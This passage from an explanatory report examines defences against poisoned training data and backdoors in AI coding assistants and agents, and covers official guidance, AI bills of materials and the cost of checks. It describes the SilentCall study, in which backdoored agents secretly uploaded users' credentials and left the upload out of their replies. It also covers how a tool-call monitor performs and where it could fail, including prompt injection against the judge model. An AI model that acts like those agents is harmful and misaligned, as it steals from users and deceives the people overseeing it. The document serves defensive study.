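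The share of working designs did not fall on average, but the team measured this on requests that contained a trigger, not on the ordinary requests that make up nearly all real use. CodeLlama's apparent improvement from 35.3% to 44.2% is doubtful, because some of the percentages reported for it could not have been calculated from all 156 tasks.

The model has to process two requests for every token, but it still generated 512 tokens in about 1.5 seconds on one graphics card. Access is a larger obstacle, because the product needs the model's scores for every token in its vocabulary, and commercial services usually reveal a few at most. The method therefore suits companies that run a downloaded model, or providers that rent out access to their own.

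Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could still hide a trigger in a functional requirement. The method should also fail against triggerless poisoning, because the full and short requests would both lead to the flaw. It may not suit ordinary software either, because the small model removes requests for security along with other descriptions of quality. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, those security requests made agents write safer code.

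### Checking each action before it happens

An agent's harmful action may never appear in the code it writes. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained agents with a backdoor that ran an extra command to upload the user's credentials (passwords and keys for other systems). The agents also did the requested work and did not mention the upload in their replies, so a user who read only those replies would have had no sign of it.

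The team's main defence checks each tool call, a request from the model to run a command or use another program, before the product carries it out. A small classifier with 66 million parameters first rates the call as safe, warning or critical, without reading the conversation. It passes critical calls to a judge, a larger language model that reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies the call. The test used 10,007 calls.

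| Monitor | Malicious calls caught | Legitimate calls flagged | Average delay per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 4 ms |
| Classifier and Qwen3.5-2B | 100% | 1.73% | 520 ms |
| Classifier and gpt-5-nano | 100% | 0.67% | 1,990 ms |
| Classifier and Qwen3.5-0.8B | 99.94% | 0.73% | 658 ms |

The smallest judge overruled the classifier on two malicious calls, which made detection slightly worse than with no judge. Sending the warnings to Qwen3.5-2B as well raised the share of legitimate calls flagged from 1.73% to 4.45%. It could not improve detection, because the classifier had already rated every malicious call as critical.

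The delay should be shorter in normal use. The published rates imply that nearly a third of the test calls were malicious, and all of those went to the judge. If almost every call were legitimate, only about 16% would go to the judge, and the average delay with Qwen3.5-2B would be about a fifth of a second. An agent making 200 legitimate calls a day would still cause three or four false alarms.

The perfect detection rate is limited evidence of how well the monitor works, because every malicious call contained the same upload command. The monitor recognised that command in thousands of conversations, though the classifier's training data had not included it. Pallakonda and colleagues did not test the monitor on a variety of harmful commands.

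This defence works with a rented model, as long as the product itself carries out the calls. It is much less effective against insecure code, because a call that saves a file with a missing login check looks like ordinary editing. The product therefore still needs the checks on the code. The judge is also a language model that reads the conversation, so an attacker might be able to influence it through prompt injection.

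### What official guidance asks for

Government agencies have published advice on both poisoned data and coding assistants, most of it not binding. NIST describes its taxonomy of attacks, by Vassilev and colleagues, as voluntary guidance, and ANSSI (2024) calls the French and German paper a series of recommendations. NIST's 2024 secure-development profile for generative AI is also voluntary. It recommends analysing training data for signs of poisoning and tampering before using it.

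The agencies largely agree that preventing poisoning is the model developer's job. ANSSI and BSI hold manufacturers responsible for selecting, securing and analysing their training data. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the NSA, CISA, FBI and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, says that those who train and fine-tune models must address poisoning. It advises them to track where data came from, sign each version, look for anomalies before training and keep a change log that nobody can secretly edit.

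NSA, CISA, FBI and partners recommend that companies using someone else's model ask the developer to certify that the training data contained nothing the developer knew to be compromised, and that they be cautious about a model without such assurances. A developer could truthfully certify this without ever having looked for poisoned data. The agencies also want developers to describe their filters and supply evidence that the filters work, which would be more informative for a buyer. They don't specify which filters to use because they consider that impractical at present.

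Their advice to outnumber a small number of poisoned examples by adding more clean data fits poorly with later research. Souly and colleagues reported a few months later that extra clean data did not stop the backdoors they tested, and Pallakonda and colleagues found the same for their agents. The advice may still help against triggerless poisoning.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has since addressed vibe coding. Its head, Richard Horne, said in March 2026 that developers must design and train coding tools from the outset not to introduce vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference*. In a blog post the same week, the agency urged organisations to verify models' integrity and expand automated review and testing, The Record reported. According to Computer Weekly, the post also discussed deterministic architectures, in which fixed rules limit what code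 can do even if it is malicious. This is the same idea as limited permissions, and it doesn't require anyone to detect the malicious code first.

The EU has some binding rules, but they don't require companies to show customers the instruction data. The AI Act requires the training summaries and technical documentation described earlier. Its security requirements explicitly cover data poisoning, but only for high-risk systems, which don't normally include general coding assistants. The Cyber Resilience Act will require companies that sell software products in the EU to choose third-party components carefully and list them. Elsewhere, a customer can make the agencies' advice binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract.

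### A bill of materials for AI

A software bill of materials lists the components in a program and their versions. When researchers find a flaw in a package, a company can search its lists for products that contain that package. A bill of materials for AI would add each model's exact version, its developer, a fingerprint of its parameter file and the model it was tuned from. A detailed one would also name the datasets used at each stage of training, with their versions and sources. Work on such lists continues, and ANSSI's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* page includes a publication on software bills of materials among the agency's joint international work.

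The list would not by itself reveal poisoned instruction data. If it named a public collection of coding examples that was poisoned before publication, the fingerprint would still match, as with a signed dataset. Someone would have to examine the examples to find the poison.

If somebody found the poisoned data, every company could use the list to check whether its models had trained on that version of the collection. This works only if the model's developer named the collection, because a company that rents a model can copy into its list only what the developer discloses.

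The online shop's bill of materials would list the PDF package, which is part of the finished product, but it would not normally list the model that wrote the invoice page, because the shop's website doesn't contain that model. ANSSI and BSI recommend that companies keep a separate record of the assistants they use. After a public poisoning incident, the company could use this record to find out whether it was affected. To find the affected code, it would also need to know which model wrote each change.

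### Who pays for the checks

The agencies give model developers the main responsibility for preventing poisoning, but the companies that use the models pay for most of the checks described here, including the scanners and reviewers, and deal with the false alarms. eu-LISA notes that a company that runs a model on its own servers also becomes responsible for the model's security operations and liable if there is an incident.

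This can leave a model less safe than it would be if one company paid for both the losses and the work to prevent them. Suppose that 1,000 companies use a model and each loses $20,000 a year to flaws in the code it writes, for a total of $20 million. If the developer could halve those flaws for $2 million a year, its customers would save $10 million. But the developer gets none of that money unless customers will pay more for the safer model, and they may not be able to tell that it is safer.

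Large companies can spread the cost of a security team over many products. A small company or a volunteer who maintains an open-source project may run only a free scanner, or nothing. The people who use the resulting software bear the remaining risk, and they usually don't know which model wrote it.

The developer cannot do all the work either. Only the shop knows which customers may see which invoices, so it would have to test that rule even with a clean model. But the shop cannot search the instruction data of a model it rents, however much it spends.
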